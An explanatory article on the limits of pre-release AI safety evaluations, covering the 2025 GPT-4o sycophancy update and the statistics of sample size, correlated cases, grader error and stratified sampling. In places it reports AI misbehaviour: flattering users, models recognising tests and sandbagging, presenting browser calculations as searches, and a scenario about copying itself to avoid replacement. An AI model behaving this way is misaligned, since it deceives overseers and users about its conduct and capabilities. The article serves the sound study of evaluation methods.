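# How reliable are AI safety evaluations that are announced in advance or run on selected test cases?

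## What these tests are and how a failing product can pass them

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run these tests before releasing a new language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Some governments also run their own. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

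Developers usually know beforehand when a test will happen, who will run it and roughly what it will contain. The test cases are usually few, hand-picked, or both. Much of what goes wrong with AI products is routine failure, meaning harmful or wrong behaviour that arises in ordinary use without anyone trying to provoke it. It is unclear whether such tests can find routine failures, and in at least one well-documented case a battery of tests did not.

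### The parts of a test

A safety evaluation needs a system, a set of cases, a grader and a pass rule.

The system is whatever the tester queries. That may be the bare model, or the model together with its filters, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation). According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute of its first year, outside testers need a "helpful only" version of the model as well as the version the public will get, because safeguards can hide what the model can do.

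Cases range from single questions to long tasks for an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools. One common agent task is to break into a target computer and find a hidden "flag". A curated test set consists of cases that the evaluator chose or wrote. For a representative sample, the evaluator instead draws cases with known probabilities from production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released system, so that rates in the sample estimate rates in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the industry's usual material as prompts that someone invented or real prompts that someone selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial, which means that nearly all of it is curated.

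The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The AI Security Institute uses models to grade many answers against rubrics written by experts, and checks those grades against human ones. The pass rule turns the grades into a decision, and without one a test can inform people but cannot stop a release. This rule is often the vaguest part of a test. In that first-year account, the institute still described it as a goal to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold.

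### Who runs them, and why so late

Developers do most of the testing themselves, but they also give access to government bodies and outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. By May 2026 the US government's tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 model assessments and had access agreements with all five leading American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Those agreements are voluntary, as is the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026) covered that August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses a model's safety.

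Testing is concentrated just before release because it is supposed to inform the release decision, the final model does not exist much earlier, and outsiders cannot test it until the developer gives them access. The AI Security Institute estimated that a light automated round would take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that the deepest kind, with expert attackers, would take several weeks. By July 2026, some testers were getting days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. To cope with the rush, the institute designed each evaluation and drafted the report before the model arrived.

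This arrangement more or less guarantees advance notice, which here means that the party being tested knows beforehand the date, the examiner, the content or the version to be tested. In an unannounced test, that party knows none of these. A tester who depends on the developer for access will struggle to run an unannounced test.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. A model that has the knowledge to guide someone through building a bioweapon but always refuses has the capability without the propensity.

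Testing whether a model can do something requires nearly the opposite approach from testing how it tends to behave. To test capability, the tester tries as hard as possible to get the model to succeed, using better prompts, adding tools and turning off the safeguards. A clear success is strong evidence of the capability, even if no ordinary user would ever type that prompt. To test behaviour, the tester needs a failure rate, the share of a defined set of conversations or tasks in which the failure occurs. That rate depends heavily on which cases are in the set, so hand-picking hard ones, which makes sense when testing capability, can make it misleading.

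Most routine failures are matters of behaviour, though some come from a lack of capability, as when a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose because the right one was never in its training data. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. One of the four propensities it covers is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of offering opinions beyond one's knowledge. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, where a capability test would normally need only a level of difficulty. Two bounds suit propensities because a chatbot can be too agreeable or too contrary, whereas more skill rarely hurts.

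Government tests tend to focus on what a model can do. CAISI's core work concerns cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and a reassuring result in those areas is almost no evidence of whether a chatbot will tell a user to stop taking advice from doctors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a routine failure getting through a developer's tests is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The main source is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, a week after the update launched.

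The problem began in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the developer scores a model's responses with a mix of reward signals and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and agreement meant to please the user).

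OpenAI then reviewed the update. Offline evaluations, which score a model on stored sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users who got the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that this version, known internally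 as HH, beat the other candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that the worry was about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people found the failure before launch and the company gave their finding too little weight, which is a different problem from not having a test for it.

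OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it went with the test results.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once about absurd flattery; one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly removed much of the problem, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million at the time.

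The rollback was only a partial fix. The company restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included the March version. People had used that version for weeks without comparable alarm. Relying on users to complain will catch failures that are sudden and ridiculous, but it may well miss milder ones that people enjoy.

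The A/B test was the only check that used real people in ordinary conversations, but it still missed the model's flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use, and flattery earns approval. OpenAI had also just added thumbs ratings to the training, so it was judging the model partly by what it had trained the model to maximise. This made a good score almost certain.

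### How general the gap is

One bad launch proves little about testing as a whole, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. According to the report, many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) fail to measure the skill they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. It also notes that no set of tests can anticipate every use. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

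The studies they cite on real behaviour matter most for routine failures. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so the experiment reproduced the pattern seen with GPT-4o under controlled conditions. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

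Bengio and colleagues put no overall number on the gap, and a single number probably would not mean much. Their evidence stops in December 2025. But they judge that reliable testing before release became harder over the preceding year, and they warn that the risks are not necessarily low just because a team of testers finds none.

### Four ways to pass wrongly

A product that fails in ordinary use can pass a test that has too few cases. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 ordinary conversations will miss it about 95% of the time, but it would occur about 50,000 times if 500 million users each had one conversation. Expert testing is especially limited in this way because testers usually try each scenario only once.

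A failing product can also pass because the test cases were unrepresentative, and adding more cases of the same kind does not help. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, OpenAI reports results from conversational safety tests but says it does not believe they reflect real-world risk for a coding model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related criticism of tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that a safer one will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would copy itself. A working agent would find the same news in an email, between lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would not be asked what it would do. They concede that the evidence on how far models' answers differ from their actions is still preliminary.

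A developer can also train its model on the test questions, or similar ones, if it knows them. This raises the model's score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. It can happen by accident, because published tests can end up in training data. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, it could mean the companies are training on it. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose cases the developer has not seen. For this reason, the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log the questions it sends to their models.

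Lastly, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to consider that it is. A model that treats a case as a test may answer more carefully than it would answer a customer. In tests of dangerous skills, a model may instead underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments.

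OpenAI's researchers accept most of this. Williams and colleagues criticise conventional pre-release tests for covering too little, using unrepresentative prompts and being recognisable as tests, but they do not list preparation by the developer as a problem. All four ways of passing also assume a grader that marks failures as failures, which the GPT-4o user trial lacked.

### What notice can change

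A finished model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same before, during and after a test, whether or not the date is announced. This differs from the usual case for surprise inspections, in which a factory can tidy up before a visit and lower its standards afterwards. Because announcing a test doesn't change the weights, advance notice can affect the results only through the developer's actions or the model's recognition of the test.

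A developer given notice of a test can train the model further on similar material, submit a different version, tighten a filter or rewrite the system prompt. If the product runs on the company's own servers, some of these changes take only hours. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery by changing its instructions late on a Sunday night, and any developer could make a similar change just before a test and reverse it the week after. A developer can therefore tidy up the product around the model before a test, as a factory owner might tidy up before an inspection.

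A model can recognize a test from clues in the material itself, such as a contrived scenario or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Keeping the date from the company doesn't remove these clues, so a surprise test built from artificial cases can catch the developer unprepared and still be recognizable to the model. A test on real conversations may give the model no clues even if it is announced months ahead, though the developer may then have all the time it needs to prepare.

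## How many test cases a claim needs

A testable claim names a failure, the kind of use in which it might occur, a rate that it stays below and a level of confidence. No number of test cases could confirm a developer's announcement that its model simply "passed". "ChatGPT is not sycophantic" names only the failure. A testable version would be "In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 1 response in 1,000 praises a plainly bad plan, with 95% confidence", which also means the tester must count responses rather than conversations. This choice of unit matters because a long conversation can contain dozens of responses, so a failure in 1 response per 1,000 could affect several conversations in every 100.

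OpenAI has published a claim in roughly this form. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved after release, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's or user's intentions) would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate. The rate depended on the sample size, and for about 700,000 sampled items it was 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). The traffic came from the second and third weeks after release and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the claim doesn't cover those.

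The audit found no new type of behaviour. The 95% confidence level assumed that there would be at most ten new types and that the automated audit would find every type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for the second assumption is thin, since it rests on one earlier, fairly common failure that the audit would have caught. But both assumptions are stated in writing, so sceptics can dispute them directly.

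### What a run with no failures rules out

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of responses, and a tester draws n responses independently. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, so the probability that all of them are fine is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the tester sets this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent cases produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

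James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

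If an AI passes all 500 cases in a test, the rule sets a 95% upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.6% or higher, a run with no failures would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. If one of the 500 cases fails, the limit rises only to about 0.95%.

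The same formula gives the chance of detecting a failure whose rate is known. A test of 500 cases will miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses 61% of the time, because 0.999^500 is 0.61. On a service that gives 10 million responses a day, that failure would happen 10,000 times a day. The tester needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. A test of 3,000 cases would produce about three examples on average, which is too few to estimate the rate with any precision. OpenAI assumed that an audit needs ten examples before it can be relied on to notice a pattern, and a 95% chance of getting that many requires about 15,700 cases.

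Many failures that OpenAI tracks are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The table applies these formulas to some rates Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's real traffic. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Failure | Rate per 100,000 responses | Chance that 500 cases contain none | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
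| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 58% | 2,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 73% | 4,700 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 84% | 8,500 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 93% | 22,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 98% | 81,000 |

A test of 500 randomly drawn responses would probably miss any given one of these. OpenAI can use far larger samples, but these also have a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest behaviour that its replays of past conversations could measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million about 90% of the time. Testers can measure rarer failures with the same sample size by drawing more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards (stratified sampling), but they need to know which conversations are risky.

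### When a clean result is strong evidence

The rule of three gives an upper limit but doesn't say how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a recent preprint, answers this with a likelihood ratio. The tester compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an elevated rate or that it fails at an acceptable one. The ratio is the probability of a clean run under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

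likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur works this through for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with the acceptable rate set at half the elevated one. When the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the elevated rate a probability of about 7%. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person would go from 50% to about 44%. At 1%, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so a clean run is surprising. At 0.1%, it would average only about half a failure, so a clean run is likely from either model.

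A clean run, meaning one with no failures, is strong evidence when the failure in question is common. If the elevated rate is 1%, 458 clean cases are enough to cut the odds that the model has that rate by a factor of ten, so the view that benchmarks are close to worthless seems too pessimistic. Kaur calculates that, at 1%, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. At that rate about five failures are expected, so seeing only one is also evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only below about 0.13%.

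A reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but a run without failures doesn't show that it can't, however many test cases the run includes.

Kaur then asks what happens when the tester can afford only so many cases. If the tester wants to cut the odds by a factor F, and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, the number of cases needed is about 2 × ln F / p, where p is the elevated rate. Setting the number of cases to the largest affordable number, N, and solving for p gives a boundary:

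boundary rate ≈ 2 × ln F / N

Below this rate, even a perfect score on every case the tester can run won't cut the odds by a factor of F. With 100,000 cases and F = 2, the rate is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that below this rate, testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends heavily on F and N. A regulator who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs F = 100. With 100,000 cases, that raises the boundary to about 1 in 11,000. More cases lower it. With 700,000, the size of OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic, the boundary for F = 2 is about 1 in 500,000. The self-harm rate in the table, about 1 in 27,000, is therefore high enough to test with 100,000 cases if they need only halve the odds, but much too low if they must cut the odds a hundredfold.

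The result depends mainly on the cases being approximately independent and on the rule for what counts as a failure staying fixed. A stricter rule that also counts borderline responses raises the failure rate and can bring it back above the boundary, but the claim is then about a broader kind of failure. Kaur also assumes the failure rates, since published measurements are scarce. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it with a calculator, so the lack of peer review matters less than it would for an experiment. I am more worried about people applying the result to the wrong population. A model that handles 520 blunt harmful requests without failing could still fail at any rate in ordinary conversation.

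Skilled attackers can partly get past this boundary. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke a failure and adapt each attempt to the last. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Doing the same with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 0.1%. Kaur made up these success rates as an illustration, and a tester would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe. An expert who sends 100 prompts has run only one trial if each prompt builds on the last.

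Claims that one model is safer than another need more test cases than claims about a single model. If a model fails on 1% of cases, 299 cases give a tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often, the tester needs about 3,700 cases for each model.

### Related cases count for less

Evaluators often write one scenario and then vary the names, the wording or the setting. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated cases. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

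design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a test uses 500 prompts made from 50 templates, with ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 prompts count as about 91 independent ones. If none produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.6% it would give for 500 independent prompts. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this kind of formula is only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template. With the same inputs, that model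 gives a limit of about 2%. By either method, the test supports a much weaker claim than 500 independent prompts would.

Correlations in practice can be well above 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9, so the design effect was about 40 and the effective sample size was only 127 to 133. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an alignment study, used many paraphrases and repeated responses. Treating every row of one of its measurements as independent would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

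Variants still help a little. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on 100 templates of mathematics problems, with 20 versions of each. This made the scores about as precise as 213 single problems would have, but halving the remaining error would take about 400 templates. A tester with a fixed budget usually gains more from writing a new scenario than from rewording an old one.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did not match the majority of 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts. Repeating a prompt therefore helps to establish how a model handles it, but does not increase the number of prompts tested.

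Developers don't always make clear which of these they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 harmful results from 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not what share of the responses users receive would be harmful.

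Agents add a further complication because they can try a task many times and may keep their progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where testers start the agent ten times at each stage and it always fails. Suppose the testers want to claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. Their results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every stage it has completed. Both numbers assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the test, and the test doesn't check that.

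### Allowing for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far assume a grader that makes no mistakes. Two numbers describe a real grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag.

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity checks 100,000 responses with a true failure rate of 0.1%, it flags 90 of the 100 real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99,900 acceptable responses, or about 500. Only about 15% of the roughly 590 flagged responses are real failures, and the measured failure rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

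Many model graders do worse than this. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 of them on conversations between people and AI companions, and each flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a grader missed no real violations in one comparison, but only 29% of its flags were correct. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to grade, since most of it doesn't involve sensitive subjects. OpenAI's grader flagged only 3.7 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for self-harm, so at most 3.7 in 100,000 were false alarms, though we can't tell from this how many of the flags were correct.

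If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for model graders. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled, and its confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in both those responses and the test itself.

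When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If the tester in the example believes that the specificity is 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%. If the tester believes it is 99.4%, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 19,000 acceptable responses. A smaller set can be badly misleading even if the grader makes no mistakes on it. If the grader raises no false alarms on 500 acceptable responses, the rule of three implies that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the failure rate being measured.

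Having people check the flagged responses takes much less work. In the example, they would read about 590 responses and confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100, and the specificity no longer affects the estimate. Asking the same model to grade each response several times is a poor substitute, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

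Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. In the example, ten of these are among more than 99,000 unflagged responses, so reading a few hundred at random would probably find none. A tester can instead give the grader known failures and count how many it catches, but these may be easier to spot than those that occur in real use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking the grader on a random subsample of the test's own cases, because errors may be concentrated in the difficult ones. This is sound advice, but the subsample would have to be very large for a failure this rare.

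Low sensitivity is especially dangerous when the result is clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader for live transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing on one dataset. The correction formula can't correct a result like that, but the tester can divide the rule-of-three limit by the sensitivity. With 500 clean cases and a sensitivity of 20%, the limit is 3% instead of 0.6%.

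Supporting the claim that fewer than 1 response in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 independent cases if the grader catches every failure, and about 3,330 if it catches 90% of them. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable responses, it will produce about 17 false alarms even if the model never fails, and people can read those in an afternoon.

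## Choosing cases that represent ordinary use

The sample sizes above assume that testers draw their cases at random from the kind of use the claim covers. Most safety tests don't choose cases this way, so a test with no failures usually supports a claim about the chosen prompts and little else. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about settings it doesn't cover.

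Some testers write their own cases. Anthropic, for example, wrote single messages about suicide and self-harm and sorted them into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous groups. Testers can use a set like this to check whether a model treats a person in crisis differently from someone researching suicide prevention. The set doesn't measure how often users send either kind of message, and it covers only situations the testers thought of.

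Other testers collect cases that make models fail. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts, almost all meant to provoke harmful responses. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Adversarial cases can prove that a failure is possible and help a developer check whether it has fixed a known weakness.

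Randomly sampling production traffic is the most direct way to estimate how often a failure happens in use. The sample can also contain failures that nobody thought to look for, though nearly all of the cases will be uneventful. For the estimate to reflect use, the tester has to run these cases on the whole product, including its system prompt. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies, which makes sense for studying the model but not for estimating failures in use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, calls testing the full system the most faithful way to evaluate a product's safety.

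### Why a score on hard cases is not a failure rate

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are risky, and the model fails in 5% of those. In the other 99% it fails only 0.01% of the time. To get the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of traffic and adds the results:

overall rate = (0.01 × 5%) + (0.99 × 0.01%) = 0.05% + 0.0099% ≈ 0.06%

A tester who uses only risky conversations will measure 5%, which is about 83 times too high. A tester who leaves them out will measure 0.01%, which is six times too low. Both may have graded every response correctly. For any number of groups, the formula is:

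overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₖrₖ

Here W is a group's share of traffic and r is its failure rate.

A chatbot's score on hard cases can improve while its overall failure rate gets worse, so the score is not simply a cautious overestimate of that rate. Suppose a new version fails in 2.5% of risky conversations instead of 5%, but its failure rate in the others rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. It looks twice as safe on hard cases, but its overall failure rate has risen by about a quarter, from 0.06% to 0.075%. An update that makes a model more careful with dangerous requests and more flattering to everyone else could easily have this effect.

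The gap between hard cases and real use can be much larger than in this example. Williams and colleagues give both numbers for GPT-5.4:

| Failure | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failure rate in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | 350 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | 1,200 |
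| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% | 0 |

The hard prompts overstated four of these rates by factors of 61 to 1,200 and missed the last two failures altogether, so no single correction factor would turn the first column into the second.

Williams and colleagues tried a separate correction for each kind of failure. They took the scores of three earlier models on the hard prompts, compared them with the same models' rates in real use, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

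log(rate in use) = α × log(rate on hard prompts) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's scores into the fitted equation. For harassment, it estimated 47.6 failures per 100,000 responses, fairly close to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing (helping with non-violent crimes), it estimated 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and if the new model never fails on the hard set, its score provides almost no information for estimating its actual failure rate.

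### What hand-picked cases are good for

Some of the most serious situations are so rare that random samples seldom include them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of active users each week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users that April, so 0.15% would be about 750,000 people.

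A random draw of 500 messages has a 78% chance of including no message with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Collecting 1,000 such messages would require drawing about two million. OpenAI instead built a test from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. A curated set is sensible here because a tester needs many examples to learn how a model treats suicidal users.

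The new version of GPT-5 gave responses that met OpenAI's standards in 91% of these conversations. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to go badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 0.05% of messages therefore would not show how often the model fails suicidal users in ordinary use.

Selecting cases that an old model failed can also make its successor look better than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Because a model's responses vary between attempts, even the old model would probably pass some of the cases it had failed if it were tested again. A new model that is no better overall would pass some too, and it may fail in other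 cases that nobody has collected yet.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with tests somewhat overstating improvement in ordinary use. On the mental-health test, the share of inadequate responses fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. For emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For self-harm and suicide, they were much closer, at 61% on the test and 65% in traffic. Other differences between the tests and the traffic could explain the gaps, and the test results and traffic estimates both showed improvement in all three areas.

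Curated tests can also help rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models behaved differently in a test than in production, but those that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. Sometimes curated cases are also the only ones available. For example, if a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, past traffic won't show how it uses that tool, so evaluators have to invent the situations.

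### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Stratified sampling lets a tester study many risky conversations and still estimate the overall failure rate. The tester divides traffic into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic.

Suppose the earlier chatbot has a million recorded conversations, 10,000 of them risky, and a true failure rate of 0.06%. If the tester can check 10,000 conversations, a simple random sample of that size would contain about six failures. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value, would be about 41% of the failure rate.

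The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for the best split in 1934. Under this rule, the tester draws from each group in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), so large groups and groups with more uncertain outcomes get more cases. In this example, about 1,800 cases come from the risky group and 8,200 from the rest. The standard error falls to about 20% of the rate. A simple random sample would need about 41,000 conversations to match that.

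The tester doesn't know the failure rates beforehand, so they must base the split on a guess or a pilot test. A bad guess reduces the advantage but doesn't bias the result.

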